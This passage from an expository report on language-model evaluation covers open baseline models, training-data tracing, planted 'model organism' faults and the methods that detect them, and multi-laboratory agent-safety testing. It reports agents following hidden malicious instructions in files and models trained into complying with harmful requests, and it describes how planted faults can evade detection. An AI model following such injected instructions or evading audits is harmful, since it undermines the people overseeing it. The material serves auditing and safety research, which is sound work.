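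Because the team had saved all this, they could return to a late checkpoint and repeat the rest of the training with one change. For models of four sizes, they repeated the last 7% of training with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. They then tested the models on WinoBias, whose sentences mention two occupations and a pronoun. The model has to choose the pronoun that fits one of the occupations. A score of 1 means it always picks the stereotyped pronoun, and 0.5 means it shows no bias.

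The retrained models scored lower on the bias test than the originals at every size, and the largest of the four, with 6.9 billion parameters, went from favouring stereotypes to favouring their opposite. Scores on a general language test hardly changed. The frequency of pronouns late in training is therefore one cause of the measured bias. Comparing two models trained on different text collections couldn't have shown this, because the collections would have differed in many other ways.

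It is less clear what changed inside the models. If half the items call for each pronoun, a model that always answered "her" would score 0.5. A fall towards 0.5 could therefore mean that a model favoured "her" in general but still linked occupation to gender. That doesn't explain the result for the 6.9-billion-parameter model, whose score fell below 0.5.

A second bias test, CrowS-Pairs, also showed less bias, but its scores changed unevenly during training. Biderman and colleagues could not say whether the models' bias fluctuated or the test was unreliable. They suggest using the suite to study how reliable bias tests are. For example, a score that jumps up and down between neighbouring checkpoints, which are only 1,000 training steps apart, probably contains a lot of noise.

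Pythia also shows why version identifiers matter. On 31 March 2023 the team overwrote the first release with a retrained one. The two largest models in the first release had used a different learning-rate schedule (which sets how much each training step adjusts the weights) from the smaller ones, so a difference between sizes could have come from the schedule. The old models remain available under a separate label, but anyone who downloaded "Pythia" before and after that date got different models. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) avoids this problem by listing each model's snapshot hash, an identifier that changes whenever the files do.

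### Olmo 3 and its successors

Pythia is a weak model by current standards. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, the largest Pythia scores around chance on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, and can process only 2,048 tokens at a time. The airline couldn't use it to study how a model handles a long fare policy.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, has released several generations of fully open models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models of 7 and 32 billion parameters that can process up to 65,000 tokens. Ai2 trained the base models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then on smaller sets of selected text and long documents. It also released the data, code, logs and checkpoints from post-training, the later stages that turn a base model into an assistant. An investigator can run the same failing items on the base model and on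 the versions after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), after preference training and after reinforcement learning to see which stage introduced the failure.

Open data also helps rule out contamination. Ettinger and colleagues point to cases where a model's earlier training data contained the test questions, so that rewarding it for arbitrary answers improved its score as much as rewarding it for correct ones. They therefore released a version of Olmo 3 for studying reinforcement learning and removed any practice problems that overlapped with the earlier training data.

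Two 2026 releases extend the set. Ai2's *Introducing Olmo Hybrid* (2026) presents a 7-billion-parameter family with a different internal design, built for a controlled comparison with Olmo 3 7B. If a failure occurs in one and not the other, there is good reason to suspect the design. Olmicro, released in November 2026, is closer to Pythia, with five sizes from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters and 1,707 checkpoints. Training the smallest takes about a day on one machine with eight processors, so a university group could repeat the main stage of training with altered data. By contrast, training Olmo 3 32B took about 56 days on 1,024 processors, which Ettinger and colleagues price at $2.75 million.

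### Tracing behaviour to training data

The simplest way to connect a model's output with its training data is to search the data for the same words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that searches trillions of training tokens for long stretches of the output that occur there word for word. If Olmo 3 promised a bereavement discount in the exact words of an airline's web page in its training data, OLMoTrace could find the page.

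However, small changes in wording can stop the tool from finding a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. The tool did well on passages of 7 tokens, but on passages longer than 15 tokens it scored about 30 to 45 points below a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranks in the results, because each new name interrupts the match. Even an exact match shows only that the text was in the model's training data, and the model might have given the same answer without it.

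Influence estimates measure how strongly each training document affected a model's answers on a test. *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Riedl and colleagues, 2026) found the estimates for single documents too noisy to use, so it added them up over 576 categories of text. The researchers sampled about 5.68 million of the 1.26 billion documents in Olmo 3's training data, according to Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack*. The model's answers to questions about social situations depended unusually heavily on literature, customer support threads and other writing about people.

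They then checked the estimates by making Olmo 3 "unlearn" the most influential documents in the literature category. Unlearning is further training that weakens what a model learned from chosen texts. Olmo 3's score on the social questions fell more than when it unlearned random documents from the same category, a comparison that matters because unlearning any text may damage a model. The study calls the result "partial causal validation", which seems right, since unlearning a document is not the same as never having trained on it.

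Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, used Olmo 3 to trace a safety failure. Ai2 reported in September 2026 that preference training had improved the model overall but made it more likely to comply with harmful requests, such as those for dangerous instructions framed as fiction. Preference training uses pairs of responses, one marked as better. Goodfire traced part of the increase to pairs in which the response marked as better complied with a harmful request and the other declined. The researchers then tested whether changing the data reduced the failure. With only the final weights, they could have measured the rise in compliance but not found the training examples that contributed to it.

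### A frozen model as a check on the harness

An open baseline can also show whether a change to the test harness affects scores, and its training data hardly matters for this use. A laboratory keeps one model fixed and reruns it whenever the harness changes. Suppose the model scores 62% on 500 questions before an update to the harness and 55% after it. If five runs on the old harness all scored between 61% and 63%, chance variation between runs doesn't explain the drop. Since the model is the same, the drop comes from the harness update.

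Comparing a drop in score with repeat runs is more sensitive than applying the usual margin of error, because the questions are the same both times and only the variation between runs matters. If the two scores came from separate samples of 500 questions, the 95% margin on their difference would be about 6 points, and a drop of 7 would barely exceed it.

The engineers can then list the questions whose result changed, perhaps 45 from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right. If most of the 45 answers break off in the middle, the likely cause is a new length limit, and the engineers can test this by restoring only the old limit. The new harness may also be better, for instance if the old scorer accepted wrong answers. Either way, the engineers can't correct other models' scores by adding 7 points, because a length limit lowers a wordy model's score more than a terse one's. They have to rerun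 every model they want to compare.

A laboratory can use a frozen model to detect only the changes that affect that model's results. The largest Pythia would be useless for checking a harness on MMLU, because it is already guessing and would keep its score even if the harness scrambled the questions. Similarly, a model that never calls a tool can't reveal that the tool is broken. A laboratory therefore needs frozen models that have mid-range scores and together use every part of the harness. It should also keep the software that runs each model, the numerical precision and the sampling settings the same, since these can change the answers too.

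A model behind a commercial interface can't serve as a common baseline, because its owner may update the model or its hidden instructions at any time. An update to Ai2's *Olmo 3* announcement shows how much a model can change under a similar name. In late 2025 Ai2 continued the reinforcement learning of its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model for another 21 days, and the model's score on one test of instruction following rose by more than 20 points. Ai2 published the result as a separate model, Olmo 3.1. If a company had made the same update without changing the name, a tester might have wrongly attributed the higher score to the harness.

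### The objection from scale

The main objection to open baselines is that they are much weaker than the systems people worry about and may not share their failures. Pythia itself provides evidence for this. Biderman and colleagues gave the models multiplication problems, with four worked examples in the prompt, and compared accuracy on the tenth of numbers that occur most often in the training data with accuracy on the rarest tenth. The table shows the gap in percentage points.

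| Training step | 160 million parameters | 1 billion | 2.8 billion | 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| 65,000 | 4.0 | 12.8 | 34.4 | 47.0 |
| 143,000 (end) | 8.6 | 12.8 | 66.0 | 75.6 |

The two larger models end up much worse on rare numbers than on common ones, though frequency may not be the whole cause, since round numbers are both common and easy to multiply. The smaller models hardly show this gap because they get most problems wrong whatever the numbers are. Someone who had studied only the 1-billion-parameter model would have concluded that a number's frequency matters little. The gap also depends on the prompt. Without worked examples, the final gap was 4 points for the 2.8-billion-parameter model and 42.2 points for the largest.

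Average scores are easier to predict. Ai2 fitted a trend line to the four smaller Olmicro models, and it predicted the largest one's average over a broad set of tests to within 0.3 points. That approach would have failed on the multiplication gap. A straight line through the final results of the two smaller Pythia models, plotted against the logarithm of size, predicts a gap of about 15 points for the 2.8-billion-parameter model, but the real gap was 66. Ai2's prediction also covered only a doubling in size, from 1.4 to 2.7 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence about systems many times larger.

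The absence of a failure in small models is therefore weak evidence that large models also lack it, and failure rates in small models don't carry over to large ones. Some failures become less common as models get larger. GPT-4 relied on two of the HANS shortcuts far less often than the much smaller Llama 2 13B. Other failures, such as mistakes late in a long task with tools, occur only in models capable enough to get that far.

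Evidence that a cause can produce a failure generalizes better to other models. Goodfire's result gives the developer of a much larger model a good reason to search its own preference data for pairs that reward compliance with harmful requests, though the developer can't use the result to predict how many harmful requests the larger model will accept. Open models are also useful for testing detection methods, which is why researchers plant faults in Olmo models. A method that can't find a known cause in a small, documented model shouldn't yet be trusted on a large one, but a method that does find it may still fail on the large model.

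Testing models of different sizes shows whether a failure grows, shrinks or appears suddenly as size increases, provided the smallest models can do the task. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), which compares the order in which models acquire skills, left out Pythia models below 410 million parameters because they performed poorly. The models should also differ as little as possible in anything besides size. All Pythia models were trained on the same amount of text, but the Olmicro models were trained on between 423 billion and 5.07 trillion tokens in the main stage, with larger models trained on more. A difference between two finished Olmicro models may therefore come from size or from the amount of training text. Comparing checkpoints at equal token counts helps, although a checkpoint from the middle of a run is not a finished model.

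A result is also worth repeating on a second model family, in case it depends on one developer's methods. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) ran its experiments on OLMo 2 7B and then on two Pythia models.

Similarly, the airline could give the bereavement questions to Olmo 3, an open model, and search its training data for the fare rules behind its wrong promises. If Olmo 3 tends to promise the discounts that appear most often in that data, the airline could predict that Model B's wrong promises will resemble other airlines' common discounts. It could check this prediction against the transcripts, without access to Model B's training data.

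## Checking that planted faults resemble natural ones

Suppose a team trains an open model to promise bereavement discounts that the policy excludes, as Model B did, then detects the planted fault with a new method. This doesn't show that the method would find such a fault in a commercial model where nobody had planted it. Researchers usually plant faults by narrow fine-tuning, training a finished model further on a small dataset about one subject. Ordinary training data is far more varied. Olmo 3's greater willingness to comply with harmful requests, for instance, came partly from bad pairs scattered through its preference data. If narrow fine-tuning leaves marks of its own, a method may detect those marks instead of the fault. It would then score well on models with planted faults but miss natural ones.

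### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that such marks exist. They examined 33 models with planted faults. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six had been trained on bad medical, sporting or financial advice, six hid a secret word in a guessing game, and one favoured cats after being trained only on number sequences.

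Their method compares activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes text. They ran 10,000 passages of ordinary text through both the original model and the fine-tuned one. For each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original's middle-layer activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the differences over all passages. They then found the words that each average most resembled. For the cat model, these included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", although the passages were unrelated to cats. They also added an average difference to the model's activations while it answered unrelated requests, a technique called steering. One model with false beliefs about cakes then began to write about a baking method.

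An AI agent with these clues identified the general subject of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only question the models. It did over 30 times better on specific details.

Minder and colleagues suspect the cause is overfitting. Every training example concerns the same subject, so the model learns a constant push towards that subject and applies it to any text. When they removed the push, the model got worse on its training data and better on unrelated text, which fits this explanation. Mixing unrelated text into the training removed most of the trace, though in some cases the model then learned the intended behaviour less well. A method that depends on the constant push would have little to detect if a fault came from a few examples in a varied dataset.

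### One quirk, seven training methods

If the traces come from the planting, the same fault should be easier or harder to detect depending on how researchers planted it. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Model Organism Lottery* on 61 models with planted faults, known as "model organisms". They used three harmless quirks, each with a trigger and a reaction. One quirk is giving false advice about baking cakes, such as heating the oven to 450°F instead of 350°F. Another is favouring Italian dishes in conversations about food, and the third is bringing up submarines in conversations about the military.

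| Training method | What the model trains on |
|---|---|
| Transcripts | Conversations that show the quirk |
| Synthetic documents | Invented news articles, advertisements and CVs that contain the quirk |
| Added preference training | Pairs of answers, with the quirky one marked as better |
| Integrated preference training | The model's original preference data, with less than 2.5% of the pairs altered or added |

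Each method except integrated training has two versions, with and without an equal amount of unrelated material, which makes seven versions in all. Integrated training repeats a real stage of post-training, so the researchers needed a model with an open training record and chose OLMo 2 1B. They also planted each quirk in Google's Gemma 3 1B. Seven versions, three quirks and two starting models give 42 models. The other 19 are OLMo cake models retrained with the data in a different order and submarine models trained on newly generated data.

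A quirk that appears more often may be easier to find, so the researchers matched the behaviour rates. They gave each model 435 prompts containing the trigger, and a language model judged whether the reaction appeared. They adjusted the amount of training data and the learning rate until the versions of each quirk had similar rates, nearly all within 6 percentage points of the integrated version. AuditBench, another collection of planted-fault models, also varies the training method but doesn't match the rates. Szablewski and colleagues also gave each model 1,000 general prompts without the trigger, and the reaction appeared in 0.14% of the answers on average. They excluded the submarine models trained on synthetic documents from the main results because a language model could often guess the quirk from their ordinary answers.

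They then tried four detection methods:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. A second language model guesses the quirk from the descriptions.
- In activation steering, a language model guesses the quirk from texts written with and without the added difference in activations.
- The logit lens converts activations at a given layer directly into the words they favour.
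- The Jacobian lens does the same after correcting for how the model's internal representation changes between layers.

The submarine models based on OLMo show how much the training method matters. The logit-lens score below is the average probability that the lens gives to words related to the quirk, counting only its top 100 words. The score is based on the difference between the faulty model and an earlier checkpoint.

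| Training method | Behaviour rate | Logit-lens score |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated preference training | 80.5% | 0.034 |
| Added preference training, mixed | 77.5% | 0.095 |
| Added preference training, unmixed | 74.9% | 0.208 |
| Transcripts, mixed | 76.6% | 0.162 |
| Transcripts, unmixed | 75.2% | 0.687 |

The highest score is about twenty times the lowest, but the model with the lowest score mentions submarines most often. Someone who tested the logit lens only on the last model would think it worked very well.

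Activation oracles also identified the quirk less often in the integrated versions, in 10.8% of attempts compared with an average of 41.1% across the trained models. With both oracles and steering, the integrated version had the lowest or second-lowest score for almost every quirk and both starting models. One exception came with the logit lens, where the integrated OLMo model had the highest score of the seven for the Italian-food quirk, though at a layer where scores hardly ever rose above the noise. The researchers estimated that noise by having the judge for one quirk score models with a different quirk.

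No other training method made quirks reliably easy or hard to find. Mixing in unrelated material made the quirk clearly harder for oracles to find in two of eight comparisons, clearly easier in two, and made little difference in four. Minder and colleagues had found a reliable reduction with much less unrelated material. About 36% of the chat data that Szablewski and colleagues mixed in were duplicates, which might explain part of the disagreement. New training data for the submarine quirk also changed the scores, even though the behaviour rates stayed similar. Changing only the order of the training data made little difference, so chance in training probably doesn't explain the gaps between methods. But Szablewski and colleagues repeated only the cake models this way, and the cake quirk was already hard to find in most of them.

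They also trained 96 models on the answers of faulty models, a process called distillation. Each "student" started as a clean Gemma model if the faulty model was OLMo, and vice versa. Oracles found the quirk in 16.3% of attempts on students of the trained models, less than half the rate for the trained models themselves. Students distilled from a model with added preference training were at least as hard to diagnose as the integrated models, and cost much less to produce.

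Integrated training is plausibly realistic because it changes few examples in a real training stage. Distilled models are useful as hard cases, but being hard to diagnose doesn't make their faults natural. A more direct check would run the same detection methods on a natural fault with a known cause, such as the one Goodfire traced in Olmo 3, and on planted versions of it, to see which versions give similar scores. The evidence so far comes from models with about a billion parameters and from harmless quirks. Faults that enter during the first stage of training may behave differently.

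### Damage to the rest of the model

A model can show the planted behaviour at the right rate and still be a poor test if the training has damaged something else. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) proposes three kinds of check, all of which compare the trained model with the original.

They first measure the behaviour with and without the trigger. They then test whether the model has kept its general knowledge, using MMLU, and its conversational ability, using MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers to 80 questions. Finally, they test naturalness in two ways. In the first, a language model classifies worked solutions to mathematics problems by whether the original or the altered model wrote them, so 50% accuracy means it can't distinguish the two. In the second, they repeat Minder and colleagues' comparison of activations and count how many of the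 resulting words relate to the planted fault.

They ran these checks on 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' OLMo models. Two of the cake models gave false baking advice at about the same rate, 71%, but in ordinary conversation one answered normally and the other kept repeating itself. Szablewski and colleagues reported rates of only 23% to 31% for these cake models, so the two studies' figures are not comparable, perhaps because they used different prompts or judges. Across the seven cake models, MT-Bench scores ranged from 3.85 to 5.59, compared with 5.34 for the original. The model trained on transcripts with chat data mixed in scored lowest.

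Such damage can make a planted fault artificially easy or hard to find. The two cake models trained on synthetic documents kept their conversational ability, but nearly a quarter of the words from their activation differences were about cooking, which makes the fault too easy to find. Another set of models follows a hidden rule when deciding whether to buy a car. Their makers trained them to answer with only "yes" or "no", which makes the rule too hard to find. When an auditor asked one of the released models to explain its decision, the model gave no explanation. Failing to find the rule by questioning these models would reveal little about how well questioning works on a normal model.

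Wang and colleagues also planted biases in a medical setting. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to favour a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman, aggressive treatment when the patient is young, and a low dose when the patient is Asian. Preference training preserved medical accuracy better than training on example answers. Mixing in chat data made the model's reasoning less natural in all six comparisons. With one chat dataset, 11.1% of the reasoning contained bulleted lists, compared with 1.5% in the original model. The activation differences of the unmixed models already revealed almost nothing, so there was little for mixing to remove.

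Together, the three studies suggest measuring the traces first and mixing in other data only if there is a trace to remove. The builder then has to measure again, because mixing doesn't always weaken the trace. In the cake models trained on synthetic documents, the trace was slightly stronger with mixing (25.2% of words related to the fault) than without it (22.5%).

### Merging a faulty model with its original

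Wang and colleagues propose repairing some of the damage by averaging the weights of the faulty model with those of the original:

W = (1 − q)W_base + qW_fault

Here W_base is the original weights, W_fault is the weights after planting, and q is a number between 0 and 1. If a weight was 0.50 before planting and 0.60 after, q = 0.8 gives 0.58. Setting q = 1 gives the faulty model, and q = 0 gives the original, with all its abilities and no fault. Lowering q therefore recovers ability and naturalness but risks losing the planted behaviour.

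The method is useful because the behaviour and the damage don't change at the same pace as q falls. For one model with the age bias, the behaviour rate was 72% at q = 1 and still about 75% at q = 0.8, but it fell below the researchers' threshold at 0.6 and lower. As they lowered q over the range they tested, medical accuracy rose from 82% to 97% of the original model's, and the naturalness of the reasoning rose from 0.91 to 1, the original's value. A builder can try several values of q and keep one that retains the behaviour with little damage.

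The behaviour rates come from only 50 questions, so each has a 95% margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The rise at q = 0.8 is probably noise, and a modest drop could have gone unnoticed. A builder should therefore measure the chosen version again on new questions. Merging makes a model resemble its original, which is not quite the same as making the fault resemble a natural one, because a natural fault may well come with other changes in the model.

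### A correlation across 19 models

Wang and colleagues then asked whether damage predicts how easily a method finds the fault. Among the 19 OLMo models, the logit lens worked better on those with better general knowledge. The Spearman correlation was 0.76 after the researchers subtracted each quirk's average to make the three quirks comparable. This is the opposite of what one might expect, since a less damaged model should carry fewer traces.

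With 19 models, the 95% interval runs from 0.39 to 0.92, so the relationship could be fairly weak or very strong. It also holds for only one version of the logit lens, which reads the faulty model's activations without comparing them with the original's. The correlation was 0.16 when the lens used the difference between the two models, and slightly negative for activation oracles. The scores behind the 0.76 correlation are tiny. In the submarine models, the lens gave words related to the quirk a total probability of 0.00016 to 0.00087.

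The training method explains most of the correlation. Models with preference training tended to have both better general knowledge and higher lens scores than models trained on transcripts or documents. Combining two such groups can produce a strong overall correlation even if knowledge and lens scores are unrelated within each group. The result gives builders a reason to measure retained ability, but it doesn't show them how to correct detection scores.

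The car-buying models show how such a correlation can mislead. Models with better knowledge and conversation scores also had rules that were easier to recover, whichever of several tools the investigator used. But the same was true for an investigator that saw only ten of the model's yes-or-no answers and never interacted with it, so the model's abilities can't have helped. Wang and colleagues found that simple rules were easier to recover and that planting them did less damage to the model. Once they controlled for the rule's complexity, the correlations disappeared.

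In the medical models, even the direction of the correlation varied. The Jacobian lens surfaced more words about the race bias in models with better medical accuracy, but fewer about the gender bias in models with better conversation scores.

### The defence of planted faults

Planted faults are still useful because the tester knows the right answer, which nobody does for a commercial model. With clean controls, the tester can count both misses and false alarms.

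A method's failure to find an easy planted fault is also more informative than its success. Suppose, for illustration, that a method that works on natural faults would find an easy planted fault 95% of the time, and a method that only detects traces of fine-tuning would find it 80% of the time. A success then multiplies the odds that the method works on natural faults by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, which is hardly any evidence. A failure multiplies them by 0.05/0.20, or one quarter.

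Szablewski and colleagues' results are worrying. Several methods often failed to find the quirks even with an earlier checkpoint of the faulty model for comparison. The methods generally did worse without one, and an auditor of a commercial model often has no such checkpoint.

This argument holds only if the case was easy. A miss means less if the planted behaviour rarely appears, or if the training has left the model unable to hold a conversation. A success is stronger evidence only if the method also works on versions of the fault with few traces. A benchmark therefore needs both easy and hard versions, with separate results for each.

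### An acceptance checklist

The checklist below uses a planted version of Model B's fault. The trigger is a question about a bereavement fare, and the model reacts by promising a discount that the policy excludes.

The builder needs to measure how often the fault appears without the trigger, using two kinds of prompts. Unrelated prompts show whether the fault has spread to all conversations, while prompts that differ only in the trigger show whether the model responds to the trigger or to something that usually accompanies it. The rate on the second kind need not be zero. In Wang and colleagues' medical questions, the biased answer is sometimes correct for a patient outside the group, so the builder has to compare the rate with how often that answer is correct.

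Checking for naturalness can be circular. Suppose a builder rejects every model whose activation differences reveal the fault, then tests a detection method that reads activation differences. The method will do badly because the builder has removed the cases where it works. It is better to keep those models and label them as easy.

Clean controls should go through the same kind of training as the faulty models. If a control were just the original model, a method could tell it from the faulty one by detecting any fine-tuning, without recognizing the fault. For preference training, the builder could use the same customer questions but mark a correct answer as better. The number of controls also matters, because a method that raises no false alarms on 20 controls could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

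| Check | What to measure | What to do about a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour rate | How often the model promises an excluded discount on new bereavement questions, compared with the original model | Retrain if the rate is close to the original's or far from that of the other versions |
| Rate without the trigger | How often it makes such promises about other fares and in unrelated conversations | Add examples of correct behaviour without the trigger, and retrain |
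| Retained ability | General knowledge, conversation and ordinary customer service, compared with the original | Try preference training or merging, then repeat every check |
| Naturalness | Whether a judge can recognise the model's ordinary answers, and whether its activations on unrelated text reveal the fault | Fix recognisable answers, and label models with revealing activations as easy cases |
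| Several training methods | Detection scores for versions made from transcripts, documents, preference pairs, integrated training and distillation, at similar behaviour rates | If the scores differ widely, report each version separately |
| Clean controls | How often the detection method reports a fault in models with the same training but correct fare answers | If it does so about as often as in faulty models, don't count its successes as detections |

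## Running the same test in several laboratories

The airline found that Model B failed 40 of 50 bereavement questions, or 80%. Suppose a second laboratory asks the same model the same questions and finds a failure rate of 56%. The results could differ without either tester having made a mistake. The second laboratory may allow longer answers, or use a cloud company that runs the model at lower numerical precision. If it translated the questions into French, the exception in the policy may have become easier to understand. Its judge, whether a person or a language model, may not count "you should qualify for a discount" as a promise. Nobody could tell from the first result alone how much of the 80% was due to Model B and how much to the airline's way of testing it.

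### Repeatability and reproducibility

Repeatability is the agreement between repeated measurements in one laboratory, and reproducibility is the agreement between measurements in different laboratories. *Metrology for AI* (Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2019) takes the distinction from ISO 5725, an international standard. The standard lists five factors that can change a result even if the measured object stays the same: the operator, the equipment, its calibration, the environment and the time between measurements. A repeatability test holds all five constant, while a reproducibility test lets them vary. In a test of a language model, the harness is part of the equipment and the human judges are among the operators.

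Suppose three laboratories each test the same model three times, with these invented scores:

| Laboratory | Scores (%) | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40, 42, 44 | 42 | 2 |
| 2 | 50, 52, 54 | 52 | 2 |
| 3 | 45, 47, 49 | 47 | 2 |

The within-laboratory standard deviation is 2 points, so the variance is 4. The three laboratory means have a standard deviation of 5 and a variance of 25. Part of that 25 comes from variation between runs, since a mean of three runs has a variance of 4/3, or about 1.3. The variance between laboratories is therefore about 25 − 1.3 = 23.7. A single score from an unknown laboratory includes both kinds of variation, so its variance is about 23.7 + 4 = 27.7. The reproducibility standard deviation is the square root of that, about 5.3 points.

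The difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single score. At the 95% level, two single scores from one laboratory must therefore differ by 1.96 × √2 × 2, or about 6 points, to exceed measurement noise. For scores from different laboratories, the threshold is 1.96 × √2 × 5.3, or about 15 points. A model that scores 57% in one laboratory is therefore not clearly better than one that scores 45% in another, although the same 12-point difference within one laboratory would be convincing. Neither threshold accounts for uncertainty from the choice of questions.

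More runs would hardly help. If every laboratory averaged 100 runs, the threshold between laboratories would fall only from 15 points to about 13.5, because averaging doesn't remove differences between laboratories. Testing both models in the same laboratory works better, because any effect of that laboratory cancels out as long as it shifts both models' scores equally.

Three laboratories are also too few to estimate precisely how much results usually differ between laboratories, though they are enough to reveal a serious disagreement. If laboratory means follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for their standard deviation runs from about 2.6 to 31 points.

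### The resolution of a benchmark

An instrument's resolution is the smallest change it can detect. Welty and colleagues argue that benchmarks have a resolution too, and that researchers compare systems without checking whether the difference is large enough for the benchmark to detect.

Welty and colleagues use the example of WS353, a set of 353 word pairs. People rated the similarity of each pair from 0 to 10, and a program's score depends on how closely its ranking of the pairs matches the ranking by average human rating. To estimate the test's resolution, they showed new raters two word pairs at a time and asked which pair was more similar. When the original ratings of two pairs differed by less than 1.8 points, there was more than a 5% chance that people could not tell which was more similar. About 46% of the rating differences between pairs are smaller than that, so much of the order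 programs must match may be arbitrary.

They also collected the ratings again with the same instructions but different people. The best of the three programs scored 0.81 on the original ratings, 0.72 on one new set and 0.64 on another. The weakest had scored 0.74 on the original ratings, so changing the raters affected the scores more than changing the program did. The programs' ranking stayed the same. Some ratings had probably changed with the times. For example, the rated similarity of "Arafat" and "peace" fell from 6.73 to 1.19.

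Their conclusion that WS353 can't separate four programs with scores between 0.74 and 0.84 is less secure. They seem to have compared the programs as if different people had rated the words for each one, but the same people's ratings were the standard for all four. A paired comparison would remove the effect of the large differences between raters and might well separate the programs.

### The joint exercises

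Government institutes have tested the same systems together. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science had published three joint exercises by November 2026, when *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined each member's part in them. The first two, in November 2024 and February 2025, showed that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes", according to *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute.

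The remaining exercise tested agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks. Its results first appeared in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The full report, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues), followed as a research paper in January 2026. Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK took part. The United States is a member of the Network but did not participate. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led one on cybersecurity. The institutes wanted to learn how to test agents more than to measure these particular ones, and they kept the models anonymous.

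The participants changed the protocol after the February 2025 exercise, which had tested conversations, with a single language model as judge. They used two judges and translated the instructions to the agents and judges as well as the tasks. Annotators had complained that seeing the automatic verdicts could influence them, so Singapore moved the verdicts to a separate sheet. Annotators also recorded whether an agent had invented facts or contradicted itself, which helps distinguish an unsafe agent from an incompetent one.

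### One test in nine languages

The strand on fraud and leaks used 156 tasks in English and eight other languages. Some tasks asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. Others were innocent, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden malicious instruction. The rest were ordinary requests with a risk the agent had to notice, such as messaging one of two people with the same name. The tools were simulated, so no agent could do real harm. An agent passed if it refused the harmful tasks, ignored the hidden instructions and handled the ambiguous requests safely.

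Model A, a large closed model, passed about 46% of the tasks on average across the languages, and Model B, a smaller open one (not the airline's), passed about 23%. Model A's rate ranged from about 33% to 57% depending on the language. Other things changed along with the language, so this range does not measure only how well safety training carries over from English.

Singapore ran the main tests on its own software, Moonshot, and the other institutes translated the tasks and judged the transcripts. Every language was therefore tested with the same software, but usually with different translators and annotators. A low pass rate in one language could come from the model, a poor translation or strict annotators. Chance also affected the results, because Singapore ran each model only once in each language.

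The choice of annotators seems to have affected the results. Model A's overall pass rate in English is 57.1% in the Canadian annex, 59.5% in the Korean and 60% in the French. On the 25 ambiguous requests in English, Australia reports that Model B passed 12% and Japan reports 28%, a difference of four tasks. Japan warns that its labels for Models A and B may not match the main report's, but most of its other English figures for the two models are close to Australia's. Seah and colleagues don't explain these differences. If all the figures come from Singapore's single English run, the differences must come from how the results were judged or counted. Seah and colleagues report that some annotators chose pass or fail in doubtful cases where others marked the task as impossible to assess. Annotators also disagreed about what was harmful, for example whether an agent may send personal data to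 a doctor without removing the patient's name.

Korea's institute, which had also checked the English judgements, compared 239 English results with the results on the same tasks in Korean. Of the 112 that passed in English, 50 failed in Korean, while only 9 of the 127 that failed in English passed in Korean. Because the same institute looked at both versions, a difference in how strictly they were judged is a less likely explanation for the gap, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the language from that of the translation.

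Translating the tools also caused problems. If a translator changes a name in the task but not in the simulated address book, the agent can't find the person. In a Hindi task, one agent translated the names into English and failed, while the other left them in Hindi and succeeded. The Hindi version also replaced M-Pesa, a Kenyan payment service, with Airtel Money, which makes the task more realistic for an Indian user but slightly different from the original.

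A weak agent can also appear safe. Model B did 8 percentage points better in Farsi than in English on the tasks about sensitive information, so pass rates alone would suggest that it was safer in Farsi. The Canadian team thinks the pass rate was higher because the models were worse at following the hidden instructions in Farsi and their tools failed more often. The team expects the models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable in it.

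### Human and automated judges

The two judge models disagreed with the human annotators on about 23% and 28% of transcripts on average, according to UK AISI. The models were usually more lenient, but Japan's results show that subtracting a few points from every automatic score would not correct for this. The table gives pass rates on the English tasks, as judged by people and by one of the judge models.

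| Type of task | A, people | A, judge model | B, people | B, judge model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 49% | 66% | 33% | 53% |
| Hidden malicious instruction | 66% | 26% | 8% | 13% |
| Ambiguous ordinary request | 68% | 68% | 28% | 72% |

The judge model was too lenient on harmful requests and, for Model A, far too strict on hidden instructions. On ambiguous requests, it scored Model B slightly higher than Model A, while people scored Model A 40 points higher. Only 25 requests were ambiguous, but the 44-point gap between the judge's and people's scores for Model B is unlikely to be due to chance. Two laboratories that ran the same agents on the same tasks could therefore disagree about which agent was safer if one relied on people and the other on this judge.

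Some of the disagreement came from the instructions to the judge. The first version listed only ways to fail, and the judge flagged some successful runs as failures. The institutes then rewrote the instructions to describe both passes and failures. France's institute noticed another flaw in the prompt, which had the judge work out the type of task even though the testers already knew it. France tried a version without this step, which removes one opportunity for error. It also tested a different model, so its results don't show how much the new prompt helped.

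### Settings in the cybersecurity strand

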